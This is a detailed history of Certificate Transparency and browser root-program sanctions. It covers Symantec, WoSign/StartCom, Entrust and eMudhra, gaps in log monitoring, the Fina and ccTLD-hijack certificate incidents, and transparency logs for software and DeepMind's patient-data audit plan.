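Google published its timetable for Merkle Tree Certificates in February 2026 in *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*. It was already testing them on real traffic with Cloudflare, with a conventional certificate as a fallback for each connection. It plans to invite established CT log operators to help launch the certificates publicly in the first quarter of 2027, and to admit other CAs in the third. Chrome will accept lifetimes of up to 47 days and encourage seven, while Apple intends to make seven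 days the limit. Cloudflare expects its own CA to start issuing in early 2027 (Zorz, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, 2026), and Let's Encrypt is aiming for some time that year.

The pressure to move quickly grew in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement named no algorithms but supported a faster move to post-quantum standards. Two days earlier, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) had promised Merkle Tree Certificates "very early next year" and reported that most other major browsers had announced support.

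As an interim measure, Chrome will stop trusting CA keys of a common type called P-256 on 15 March 2027. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, estimated from the CT logs that about 23 per cent of unexpired certificates depend on such a key. Google Trust Services, which Hurst founded, accounts for roughly two-thirds of them, so Google's browser team has imposed the largest share of the work on Google's own CA.

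Even after the new certificates are offered, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge an old-type certificate for any website, and browsers would accept it as long as they trusted the old CAs. In *Post-Quantum HTTPS Authentication Roadmap*, Benjamin and DeBlasio (2026) therefore plan for Chrome to let individual websites refuse old certificates first, and later to reject the old CAs altogether, though they give no date for that last step.

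## Why browsers stopped trusting Symantec, WoSign and StartCom

Someone who finds a bad certificate in a log still has to persuade a root program to act. A root program's strongest sanction is distrust, which means it stops accepting a CA's certificates, either at once or in stages. Browser makers removed DigiNotar, a small CA, in about a week. Symantec, the first big company the logs exposed, had issued more than 30 per cent of all valid certificates at the start of 2015, according to Google.

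### Symantec's test certificates, 2015

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, an American security company that had bought several of the oldest CAs, had created it during a test. The precertificate was for an extended-validation certificate, a type Symantec already had to log. Symantec investigated and reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. These covered five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera.

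Sleevi (2015) wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Google then found several more questionable certificates with "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Google gave its results to the other root programs on 6 October so they could check them independently. Six days later, Symantec announced that a second search had found another 164 certificates across 76 domains, and 2,458 certificates for domains nobody had ever registered.

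The first certificate came from the logs, which also showed that Symantec's count of 23 was too low. The larger totals came from Symantec's own records, because Symantec did not yet have to log its ordinary certificates. Sleevi thought wider logging might have revealed the problem sooner.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a public list of findings against the company, dates Symantec's improper issuance of test certificates from April 2009. Symantec said that some of its testers could request certificates without review, and that the staff who checked applications had sometimes skipped steps when a colleague made the request. Most of the bad certificates were for unregistered domains, which industry rules had allowed until April 2014. Symantec fired three employees. It maintained that none of the certificates had left its network, but Mozilla found this hard to reconcile with their presence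 in public logs.

Google continued to trust Symantec at this point, but it imposed the June 2016 logging rule and asked the company to explain publicly why it had missed the certificates that Google found. Google also wanted an outside auditor to test specific claims, including that Symantec's employees had never had access to the private keys and that nobody could tamper with Symantec's internal records. Symantec could keep its detailed repair plan confidential.

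### 127 certificates or 30,000

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate monitoring service, found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. Many came from CrossCert, a South Korean company and one of four partners that Symantec allowed to issue certificates under its name. Nothing in the certificates identified which partner had issued them, so a reader of the logs could not easily tell how large the problem was.

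Mozilla counts 127 confirmed cases. Some of these certificates named domains that neither Symantec nor CrossCert controlled. Others had misspelled domain names, or the word "test" where the customer's organisation should have been. Symantec's software had flagged some of the requests, but CrossCert's employees overrode the warnings and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. For another group of certificates, CrossCert had kept incomplete records of the telephone calls it was supposed to make to customers, so nobody could confirm that it had done the checks properly.

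Symantec defended itself by saying it had relied on its partners' audits, but under questioning those audits turned out to be weak. To save money, CrossCert had left some of the Symantec keys it could issue under out of its audit, and Symantec had not noticed. Certsuperior's audit had described inadequately trained staff issuing certificates over an insecure network. Certisur apparently had no audit against the industry's basic rules for website certificates. Only the fourth partner, Certisign, had audits that looked in order, but its latest was overdue.

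Symantec closed the partner programme and promised to recheck all of CrossCert's certificates, more than 10,000 of them. Of the other three partners' 20,000 or more certificates, it would recheck only those whose original checks it found deficient. Mozilla pointed out that Symantec would be judging those checks from the partners' own activity records, which were also suspect.

Google wrote in March 2017 that the number of certificates misissued by Symantec had grown with each set of questions, from 127 to at least 30,000. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only the 127 were misissued and that they had not harmed consumers.

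Google and Symantec were counting different things. Google's figure roughly matches the total number of certificates the four partners had issued, and nobody showed that most of these were false. Symantec's number is the better count of proven errors. But a browser can rely on a certificate only if the issuer checked who controlled the website, and for thousands of certificates Symantec could not show that anyone had done so.

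### Removing Symantec in stages, 2017–2018

Removing trust in Symantec immediately would have broken a large part of the web. Symantec accounted for 42 per cent of certificate checks in Firefox's data, though Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption because it gave so much weight to busy websites. Google also worried that people who saw error pages everywhere would learn to ignore them, and that if only one browser acted, its users would blame the browser.

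Google therefore proposed that Chrome accept only shorter-lived Symantec certificates. New certificates could last no more than nine months. For existing certificates, the limit would start at 33 months in Chrome 59 and fall with later releases to nine months in Chrome 64. Chrome would also stop displaying company names from Symantec's extended-validation certificates for at least a year.

Web developers found the schedule confusing. A site's owner would have to match the certificate's dates against a list of Chrome releases, and the site would fail the day one of those releases came out. One developer asked for warnings that grew more severe over time. Google had considered this, but a browser that only displays a warning still sends the site private information such as login cookies.

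Browser makers eventually agreed on a simpler plan with two cut-offs. Symantec would move its issuing to another company's systems by 1 December 2017. According to Mozilla, in May 2018 Firefox would reject certificates issued before 1 June 2016, and in October it would reject the rest from Symantec's old systems. Chrome's dates were April and October. Google had required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016, so outsiders could inspect the ones that browsers accepted until October. Google and Apple each ran a subordinate CA under one of Symantec's keys, and the browsers made exceptions to keep accepting certificates from both.

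In August 2017 Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival CA, for about $950 million and a 30 per cent stake in the combined company. DigiCert took over on 31 October and replaced customers' certificates with new ones from its own systems.

Most website owners replaced their certificates in time, but some waited until the last moment. By Mozilla's count, in July 2018 about 3.5 per cent of the million most popular websites still had certificates that Firefox was due to reject. In October the figure was still above 1 per cent, or more than 10,000 sites, and Mozilla postponed the final step to December, while Google went ahead in October as planned.

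### WoSign's false dates, 2016

Browser makers stopped trusting Symantec because it had been careless, and WoSign, a Chinese CA, because it had deceived them. In WoSign's case, the timestamps in the logs mattered as much as the entries.

The deception concerned SHA-1, an older hash function that had become too weak for signing certificates. Industry rules banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016, but some customers had equipment that could not handle anything newer. Browsers enforced the ban by reading the start date in each certificate and rejecting SHA-1 certificates dated 2016 or later. Because the CA writes that date itself, it could sign a certificate in January 2016, date it December 2015, and pass the browsers' check.

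Mozilla's investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, identifies 62 suspicious SHA-1 certificates, all dated 20 December 2015 in China's time zone. WoSign's report covers 64 such certificates, and Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* puts the total at "probably 67".

Six of them were extended-validation certificates and so contained SCTs. A CA obtains its SCTs before it signs the final certificate, so WoSign could not have signed these certificates before the dates of their SCTs. Three had SCTs from 4, 5 and 18 January 2016, so WoSign must have signed them after the ban began. The other three had SCTs from 31 December 2015, which proves that WoSign backdated them by about eleven days, but not that it broke the ban.

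The gap was also far outside WoSign's normal practice. Of the 898 extended-validation certificates it had issued with embedded SCTs, only these six had an SCT more than 51 hours away from the certificate's start date.

The remaining certificates had no embedded SCTs. A log entry made after a certificate was issued shows only that the certificate existed by then, so Mozilla looked for patterns in public archives of WoSign's certificates. The suspicious ones came from a template that fixed the expiry date at 29 December 2016. WoSign otherwise used this template almost entirely during office hours on Chinese working days, with a dip at lunchtime, which suggests that employees approved each certificate by hand. But the 62 certificates were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday, and their start times were spread around the clock. Either WoSign's staff had approved a record number of requests over 24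 hours that Sunday, or the date was false.

Some of the certificates also had a counterpart for the same domain, signed with the newer SHA-256. For congfubao.com, the SCTs in the two versions were 17 seconds apart, both on 5 January. In July 2016, a researcher experimenting with an online service got it to issue two new SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both dated 20 December 2015. The date appeared to be built into the software.

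WoSign conceded that it had misissued the six certificates with SCTs, and blamed delays and a software bug. It also conceded that it had misissued the researcher's two. It insisted that it had properly issued the rest in 2015, and that customers had come back months later for the newer versions. This could be true of individual certificates, but it does not explain why so many were dated the same Sunday.

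A flaw in how WoSign checked domain ownership was more dangerous than its backdating. In 2015, an applicant who had proved control of one domain could add any other domain to the request before submitting it. One applicant obtained certificates for github.com, which hosts much of the world's software. WoSign spotted these the next day because "github" was on its list of sensitive names, and revoked them. But the employee treated them as an oddity and did not report a bug, so the flaw remained for another two months. WoSign later listed 33 certificates misissued through this and a related fault. Almost a year after the certificates were issued, the applicant told Google that one of them, for an American university, still worked.

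### The hidden purchase of StartCom

The online service that gave the researcher those two WoSign certificates belonged to StartCom, an Israeli CA known for its cheap and free certificates. WoSign had bought StartCom without telling Mozilla, whose rules require CAs to disclose a change of owner. A Hebrew-speaking lawyer read the Israeli company records for Mozilla and confirmed that WoSign had held 100 per cent of StartCom since 1 November 2015, through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. WoSign at first denied any change of ownership, but in September 2016 it described the purchase as an "equity investment" and said the two businesses operated separately.

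StartCom's certificates contradicted the second claim. StartCom's website closed for an upgrade from 18 to 22 December 2015. Mozilla found that from then on the first base-16 digit of StartCom's serial numbers was always between 1 and 6, a pattern otherwise seen only in WoSign's. StartCom's quiet days also moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday. During the closure, StartCom issued three certificates for the personal blog of Richard Wang, WoSign's chief executive.

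Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. A day later a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in a log. It came from StartCom, which Tyro had never used before, and its start date was 20 December 2015, when StartCom was closed to the public. The log did not prove when StartCom had signed it. But if the start date was genuine, Tyro had ordered the certificate six months early, in the week before Christmas, and left it unused until the old one expired.

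### Conditions for readmission

On 13 October 2016, Kathleen Wilson, who ran Mozilla's root program, set out Mozilla's draft decision in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016). She concluded that WoSign had deliberately evaded the SHA-1 ban and continued the deception after Mozilla asked about it. Firefox would reject any certificate from either company with a start date after 21 October. Earlier certificates would keep working, except the backdated ones, which Mozilla would block.

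This cut-off relied on the date that WoSign had been falsifying, so Mozilla threatened to revoke all trust in both companies, immediately and permanently, if anyone discovered more backdating by any means.

WoSign could apply to return with new keys from June 2017. It first had to:

- list and carry out the changes that would prevent further violations, and forbid backdating by more than a day in its published rules
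- have a new auditor confirm the changes and audit its compliance, including a full security audit of its issuing systems
- put SCTs from at least two logs in every certificate, one run by Google and one by neither Google nor the CA itself.

StartCom faced the same conditions but could return sooner if it proved that WoSign had no control over its staff or software. Both companies said they might struggle to find a log outside Google that could handle their volume. Gervase Markham of Mozilla suggested giving them some leeway if they could show they had tried.

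Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. The ban was permanent and worldwide, but applied only to that office. In April 2015, Google had noticed rule violations in most or all of WoSign's recent certificates, and it thought a competent auditor should have caught many of them. The github.com flaw had not appeared in the next audit either. WoSign replied that such problems were too technical for most auditors to find. Mozilla said that a CA has to disclose its known problems to its auditor, so the auditor was not solely to blame.

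Neither WoSign nor StartCom regained browsers' trust. Google and Apple imposed their own restrictions, and Chrome stopped accepting the two companies' remaining certificates in September 2017. Two months later, StartCom announced that it would close.

### Entrust, 2024, and eMudhra, 2026

In recent cases, browser makers have begun to distrust certificate authorities for persistent rule-breaking, even if nobody has attacked or deceived anyone. Chrome also now uses the dates in the logs to apply its cut-offs.

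Entrust, a long-established North American CA, had issued many certificates with technical errors and repeatedly delayed revoking them. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from that November, citing years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Mozilla then set a cut-off at the end of November. Entrust arranged for another CA, SSL.com, to supply its customers, and in 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, also a CA.

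For Entrust, Chrome based its cut-off on the earliest signed certificate timestamp (SCT) rather than the certificate's start date. To get around such a cut-off by backdating a certificate, a CA would need a log operator willing to sign a false time.

The problem at the Indian CA eMudhra was more urgent. On 17 October 2026 a researcher reported that eight of its intermediate certificates, which let a CA sign website certificates without using its main key, had private keys generated with almost no randomness. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that anyone could work out the keys and forge a certificate for any website. Browser makers could not wait for customers to replace their certificates. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked all eight in Firefox by 22:59, without users having to update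 or restart anything, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google also blocked them in Chrome. Other software took longer, and Apple did not fix the command-line tools on its computers until 9 November, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline for the G1 root* (2026).

Five days after the report, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the website certificate business. The company said the business brought in about 1 per cent of its revenue and no longer justified the compliance costs and attention it required (IANS, *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident*, 2026). It also said it had revoked the affected certificates within 14 hours.

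Chrome still had to decide what to do about eMudhra's other keys, which nobody had shown to be weak. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* said that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight. Chrome would therefore reject certificates under the company's remaining root key if their earliest SCT was later than 16 November, but would continue to accept older ones.

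eMudhra's own incident report, filed on 10 November, supported this caution. The company had created eight more keys at the same session in April 2025. They were not weak, but they had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer outside the protected hardware that is meant to hold such keys, and eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules. It had revoked the corresponding certificates three days earlier. It knew of no misuse of any of the 16 keys. As with Symantec's partners, the CA lost trust because it could not produce evidence that it had done its job, and the browser makers did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed.

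### Replies, deadlines and rival sellers

Browser makers are private companies judging other companies, some of them competitors. Publishing the evidence made their decisions easier to accept. Mozilla's lists for Symantec and WoSign give each allegation, the company's reply and Mozilla's conclusion, usually with links to the certificates, so readers can check much of the case.

The replies sometimes changed Mozilla's conclusions. Mozilla struck out two allegations against Symantec. The first was that an insecure interface let customers access each other's certificates. Symantec denied this, and Mozilla found no compelling evidence to the contrary. The second was that Symantec had overlooked other partners when it promised to recheck certificates. Symantec replied that those partners could not issue website certificates. Mozilla also cleared WoSign over a certificate for alicdn.com after the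 domain's owners confirmed that an attacker had briefly controlled content on their site.

Symantec's audits for 2015 openly reported that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that nobody was reviewing system logs. Mozilla had received those audits without objecting, so it decided that it could not reasonably punish Symantec for these problems later.

Public discussion also improved the sanctions. When Wilson posted the WoSign plan, a participant noticed within half an hour that it contained two cut-off dates, 1 and 21 October. Wilson asked whether the earlier date would work. A StartCom customer replied with a certificate dated 4 October, which Mozilla would have rejected under the earlier date. Markham argued for the later date so that people who had just bought certificates would not lose them. Mozilla kept 21 October.

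Even a staged sanction hurts people who did nothing wrong. In the debate over Google's Symantec proposal, a website owner who had used StartCom complained that its removal had destroyed "all startcom user websites" and that other CAs charged more than ten times as much. Another participant answered that customers should blame the CA. The emergency block on eMudhra left no time for such a debate. Mozilla's public ticket *eMudhra* links to complaints that two Indian government websites had stopped loading.

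The harm was bearable mainly because customers could switch to another CA. InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities and research institutions, switched from eMudhra to SSL.com in November 2026 and asked its members to replace the affected certificates within days. One CA's certificate does almost the same job as another's, which is less true of AI models. Some of Symantec's customers had fewer choices, because old devices recognised only the oldest CAs, several of which Symantec had bought. The months between the announcement and the final cut-off gave these customers time to find a replacement that their equipment would accept.

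## Who reads the certificate logs and what they miss, 2018–2026

Browsers accept a logged certificate whether or not anyone has read the entry. An attacker who obtains a certificate for a bank's domain can log it, use it and hope that nobody reads the entry. Catching the attacker is up to the people who read the logs, and website owners have no duty to read them.

### Recognising a bad entry

An attacker's certificate can be correct in every field, so only the bank being impersonated can say for certain that it didn't request it. Days after Chrome began to require logging for all new certificates, the owner of a small software site wrote in *Fight Phish with Facebook (and Certificate Transparency)* (2018) that an unrequested certificate means "someone's attacking you!"

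That conclusion is less safe in a large company. Early in 2016 Let's Encrypt issued certificates for several subdomains of Facebook's domain fb.com. Facebook's own log-monitoring service detected them within an hour, The Hacker News (2016) reported. The security team later found that a company hosting some of Facebook's smaller sites had ordered the certificates with permission from another Facebook team, which had not told the security team.

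The monitoring had still worked, since an attacker's certificate would have set off the same alarm. But the log entries showed only that the certificates existed. The security team also had to know which certificates every other team and supplier had ordered before it could tell whether these were legitimate.

Facebook opened a version of its tool to the public in December 2016, letting anyone search the logs or sign up for alerts about a domain. David Huang, a Facebook security engineer, told eWEEK that the company watched other organisations' logs but did not run its own.

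When Mozilla staff discussed monitoring their own domains, they worried about the number of alerts. One expected automated renewals to produce a few thousand certificates every 90 days, too many for a person to follow, and suggested watching only the most important sites. Another counted 214 trusted certificates for Firefox and Mozilla names, all but seven of them from DigiCert, and saw no point in checking DigiCert's. Skipping those would have cut the work by 97 per cent, but it would also have missed any certificate that an attacker got from DigiCert. Attackers can use the same logs to find out which CA a company normally uses.

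People can find errors visible in a log entry without owning the domain, as Andrew Ayer did with Symantec's CrossCert certificates. *The Story Behind Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* (2023) recounts how Ayer detected 645 new Let's Encrypt certificates in June 2023 that did not work in Chrome or Safari. Programs now catch many such errors automatically. Ayer's company sells monitoring, so it has a commercial reason to read every entry. Browser makers' staff read the logs to check that CAs follow the rules, as do a few volunteers.

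### What the monitoring services miss

Most website owners cannot read the logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) identified the smallest set of logs that would cover every certificate Chrome accepted in 2018. Keeping up with those nine logs meant processing about 5 million records, or 28 gigabytes, a day. By 2022 the logs were growing by about 15 million records a day, according to *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024).

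Owners therefore rely on monitoring services, which download the entries and index them by domain name. Sun and colleagues listed 12. Some only send alerts to subscribers, while others let anyone search. The CA Sectigo maintains the best-known search site, crt.sh, which opened in September 2015, according to the Certificate Transparency project's timeline. An owner has to trust the service to return every matching entry.

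Li and colleagues tested five certificate search services on 6,000 websites: the 1,000 most popular, searched in October 2018, and 5,000 less popular ones, searched in January 2019. Because they had no complete list of certificates to compare the results with, they pooled what all five services returned for each site and measured what share of the pool each service lacked. The services missed between 12.6 and 52.3 per cent of the pooled certificates for the most popular sites, and between 0.1 and 22.2 per cent for the others, depending on the service and the popularity of the sites. Fifty of the most popular sites had only one certificate each, and every service found all 50.

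Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise with six services and 4,000 websites, searching every day for 52 days in early 2020. The daily searches let them distinguish certificates that a service returned late from those it never returned. Their pool held 964,050 certificates.

| Search service | Missing for the 1,000 most popular sites, 2018 (Li and colleagues) | Missing at some point, 2020 (Sun and colleagues) | Never returned, 2020 (Sun and colleagues) | Time to return nearly all new certificates, 2020 (Sun and colleagues) |
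|---|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0 | 6 days |
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 15 days |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0 | 2 days |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% | 2 days |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% | 3–4 days |
| Entrust | not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% | 34 days |

The 2018 figures are disputed. Kimura (2023, *Reliability of Monitors*) asked on a mailing list about Certificate Transparency policy whether anyone had fixed the problem. Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, replied that there was no credible evidence of a serious problem. Ayer had exchanged emails with one of the researchers in 2019. By Ayer's account, the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's longer results, and had counted as missing both certificates that no browser would accept and precertificates that SSLMate left out on purpose because it returned the final certificate instead. Asked for a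 single valid certificate that was actually missing, they could not supply one. Ayer said that they corrected some of these errors before publication, but not all.

Ayer has a commercial interest in SSLMate, but the later study largely supports his defence of it. Nearly four-fifths of SSLMate's misses in 2020 came with an error message, and the rest were delays. A domain owner who sees an error message knows to try again or look elsewhere. An incomplete list with no warning is more dangerous, and Facebook's and Entrust's services often returned such lists. Entrust's stopped at 5,000 results. Facebook's lost certificates when it split long results over several pages. Facebook fixed this after Sun and colleagues reported it, but capped results at 10,000, oldest first, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates.

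Li and colleagues also ran a small test that avoids the dispute about method. They obtained 102 certificates for their own domains, so they knew exactly which certificates each service should return. Four of the five services returned all 102 within eight hours. Facebook's service was still missing 21 about four weeks later.

Attackers could exploit some of the gaps. Entrust's search was case-sensitive and missed all 1,428 certificates in the 2020 sample that mixed capital and small letters. An attacker could have requested a certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which browsers treat as "www.facebook.com", and a lowercase search would have missed it. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates*, showed that malformed international text can also hide certain forged certificates from monitors. They found no sign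 that anyone had used such flaws in a real attack.

These measurements are now old, and by 2024 Google had suspended its search service. The risk that an owner never checks the services is larger than the risk that they miss a certificate. Even in 2020, the better services permanently missed very little, so an owner who used two of them would probably have seen almost everything within about a week.

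### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs certificate logs and also monitors them, alerting customers to new certificates for their domains. Between February 2024 and August 2025, it overlooked 12 unauthorised certificates for one of its own best-known services.

The service, 1.1.1.1, is a public DNS resolver, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. Millions of devices reach it by its numerical address, so its certificate has to contain that address as well as ordinary domain names. Someone who had a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 and could intercept a device's traffic could read the device's lookups and send it to the wrong websites.

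The 12 certificates came from Fina, a Croatian certificate authority. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) quotes Fina's explanation that its staff entered the wrong address while testing their system. Fina had revoked nine of the certificates by the end of July 2025, one 59 seconds after issuing it and others after several weeks, but the other three were still valid in September.

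Anyone could have seen without inside knowledge that something was wrong, because the certificates also listed names such as test1.hr and ssltest5, most of which nobody had registered, and at least one named a fictional company called TEST D.D. The first public remark about them, a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, came more than 18 months after the first certificate. By comparison, DigiNotar's first forgery was discovered after 49 days, before public logs existed.

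Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports about the certificates, which outsiders sent through its programme for security flaws on 2 September and early on 3 September. They reacted only when *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) described three of the certificates on Mozilla's public mailing list later that day. Cloudflare declared an incident about 31 hours after receiving the first report. Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

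Cloudflare wrote that it had "failed three times". First, its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Second, it had not filtered its alerts well enough, and it had too many names and certificates to review by hand. Third, the alerts were so noisy that it had not switched them on for all its domains. The second and third failures come from a problem that Mozilla's staff had foreseen. A company with many certificates gets so many alerts about legitimate ones that it stops reading them.

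Cloudflare also called the detection "a lucky one". Browsers require evidence of logging, but most of the software that connects to DNS resolvers does not, so the certificates would have worked with that software even if Fina had never logged them. Microsoft's operating systems trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, and the operating systems from Apple and Google did not. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not rule out misuse because it had no way to check Fina's assurance that it had kept the private keys under its control and destroyed them.

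Within two days of Zhang's post, readers of the mailing list had pointed out more faulty Fina certificates, all of which had already been visible to anyone with a web browser. One was for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and others were for addresses on private networks or for names containing spaces. One reader wrote that if they tried to list every mistake, "we'll be here for a while".

### The hijacked country domains of September 2026

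A year later, attackers obtained certificates that looked normal. They broke into the registries that run the country domains of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as), and changed the records that direct traffic for domains registered there. CAs rely on these records to check who controls a domain, so the attackers could pass the check for google.sl without access to Google's systems. Google said it had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong.

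Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* reconstructs part of the sequence from the logs. Let's Encrypt issued certificates for google.com.gh and youtube.com.gh on 22 September, for Google and YouTube names in Sierra Leone on the 25th, and for google.as and youtube.as on the 27th. The CAs had revoked all of these by 1 October. The news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates and counted 32 unauthorised ones across all the victims, most of them issued within about 90 minutes in each attack. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* notes that nobody had independently reproduced that count.

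*Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (Google, 2026) describes how Google staff first blocked the certificates for Google's own domains in Chrome and asked the CAs to revoke them. They then searched the logs and found certificates for other organisations. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that these organisations included several leading global brands and widely used online services. Google blocked those certificates too and contacted the organisations where it could.

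Google's staff could do this because they already knew which domain endings the attackers had taken over and roughly when. Without that knowledge, a certificate for another company's domain in Sierra Leone would have looked like any other new log entry. Even so, Google could say only that it believed the other organisations were victims, and it warned that it might have missed some. It advised owners to watch every domain they hold, including regional and unused ones. Companies tend to neglect such domains, much as Cloudflare had left some of its own without alerts.

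Owners also have to keep watching after they regain control, because a CA may reuse an earlier ownership check for a while. An attacker who passed the check during the hijack could order another certificate after the hijack ended. Google recommended that owners publish a record restricting which CAs may issue certificates for a domain and which customer accounts may request them. The record gives no protection while attackers control the domain's records, but restoring it afterwards stops them from using the earlier check to get another certificate.

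A log that nobody reads closely still preserves evidence. Cloudflare had a list of nine of Fina's certificates fifteen minutes after declaring its incident, and soon had all 12, whereas Fox-IT never completed its count at DigiNotar. But Cloudflare had failed to notice the same log entries for 18 months, and an attacker with Fina's certificates could have used them throughout that time. The threat of exposure deters only CAs and attackers who expect someone to read the logs.

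## Public logs for software, health data and AI systems, 2017–2026

Since Certificate Transparency (CT) began, engineers have built or promised similar logs for software, messaging keys, patient records and AI models. CT relies on domain owners to check the entries, and they may not do so. Outsiders can check the entries in some of the newer logs, so those logs don't rely on owners.

### Packages, signatures, firmware and messaging keys

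Since 2019, the Go language's package download tool has by default checked the hash of each new public package against the Go checksum database, a log kept by the Go team. If the hashes differ, the tool rejects the package. The first time someone requests a version, the database's server fetches it and logs its hash, which then applies to everyone. The hash does not show that the code is safe. Transparency.dev describes a free program that downloads the whole log and checks it for conflicting hashes.

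The USB Armory is a computer the size of a memory stick. Each entry in the log for its firmware (the software built into the device) identifies the source code, the tools used to build it, and the hash of the result. Anyone can run the same tools on the same code and compare hashes.

Sigstore, a free service for signing software, logs who signed what. If a thief signs something through a developer's account, the entry looks normal to everyone except the developer.

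Messaging services have a similar problem, because a company could read a customer's encrypted messages by giving the customer's friends its own key and telling them it was the customer's. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage introduced logs of customers' keys in 2023. Cloudflare relied on people to read alerts, but a customer's phone can check the log automatically because it has a record of the keys it created.

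| Log | What an entry contains | Who can tell that it is wrong | What rejects an unlogged item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go checksum database | A package's name, version and hash | Anyone, by finding two hashes for one version | The Go download tool, unless the programmer turns the check off |
| Sigstore | A signature, a certificate and the signer's identity | The signer | Verification software, if the user runs it |
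| USB Armory firmware | The source code version, the build tools and the firmware's hash | Anyone, by rebuilding the firmware | The installation program |
| Messaging keys | An account and its encryption key | The account's owner | Usually nothing, though the app can warn the user |

Anyone can monitor the Go and USB Armory logs because the files needed to recompute an entry are public. Sigstore's log and the messaging logs record something a particular person did, such as signing a file or adding a phone to an account. Nobody can recompute those entries, so that person has to check them.

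A phone that looks up its owner's account also needs to check that the log holds no second key for it. Checking this in an ordinary log requires a full download, which a verifiable map avoids. *VAMS* (2018), a paper on auditing access to confidential data, explains how the open-source program Trillian builds such a map. The map is a Merkle tree with a fixed place for each of the 2^256 possible SHA-256 hashes. Nearly all the places are empty and share the same value, so the server computes only the occupied branches. An account's hash determines its place, and a short proof shows what that place holds or that it is empty.

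### DeepMind's promised log of patient data

DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, planned to use Trillian for hospital records. The company was processing patient data for the Royal Free London hospital trust, whose staff used DeepMind's Streams app to spot acute kidney injury. In *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (2017), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Ben Laurie, who had co-designed Certificate Transparency, announced a log of everything DeepMind did with such data.

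DeepMind's systems would add an entry to a Merkle tree whenever they used patient data, giving the reason, such as checking a blood test for signs of kidney injury. Hospital staff would be able to search the entries in real time and set alarms for unusual uses. Patients might get access later. Suleyman and Laurie hoped to have the first parts working that year.

Suleyman and Laurie listed "no blind spots" among the main technical challenges in logging DeepMind's use of patient data. A Merkle tree can prove that nobody has removed an entry, but not that every use of the data produced one. If a program read a patient's record and logged nothing, the tree would still pass its checks. Browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but the patient data was already in DeepMind's data centre, where no outside party could refuse an unlogged read. They proposed mathematical proofs about the software's behaviour,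 along with expert audits of the code and the data centre.

medConfidential (2017), a British group that campaigns for patient privacy, called the work "vital for AI safety at scale". DeepMind Health (2017) told its independent reviewers that the first steps, due later that year, would include logging every access by people or machines and giving hospitals reports on them.

Later in 2017 Andrew Eland, who led DeepMind's health engineering, told WIRED UK that many practical challenges remained, particularly incompatible data formats. The resulting article, *AI has no place in the NHS if patient privacy isn’t assured*, also questioned who would read the log. The log's first version would serve only hospitals, yet the UK's data protection regulator had just ruled that the Royal Free itself broke the law when it gave DeepMind patient details for testing. A hospital that had approved an improper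 use would have had little reason to object when the log recorded it.

In June 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) published a self-assessment in which DeepMind said it was still developing the system. The design firm IF had built prototypes of an audit log for patients, using fictional data. IF's *DeepMind Health* reports that people found the full log overwhelming, so the designers showed them a little at first and more on request. The prototype that went into production was a device for checking clinicians' identity cards.

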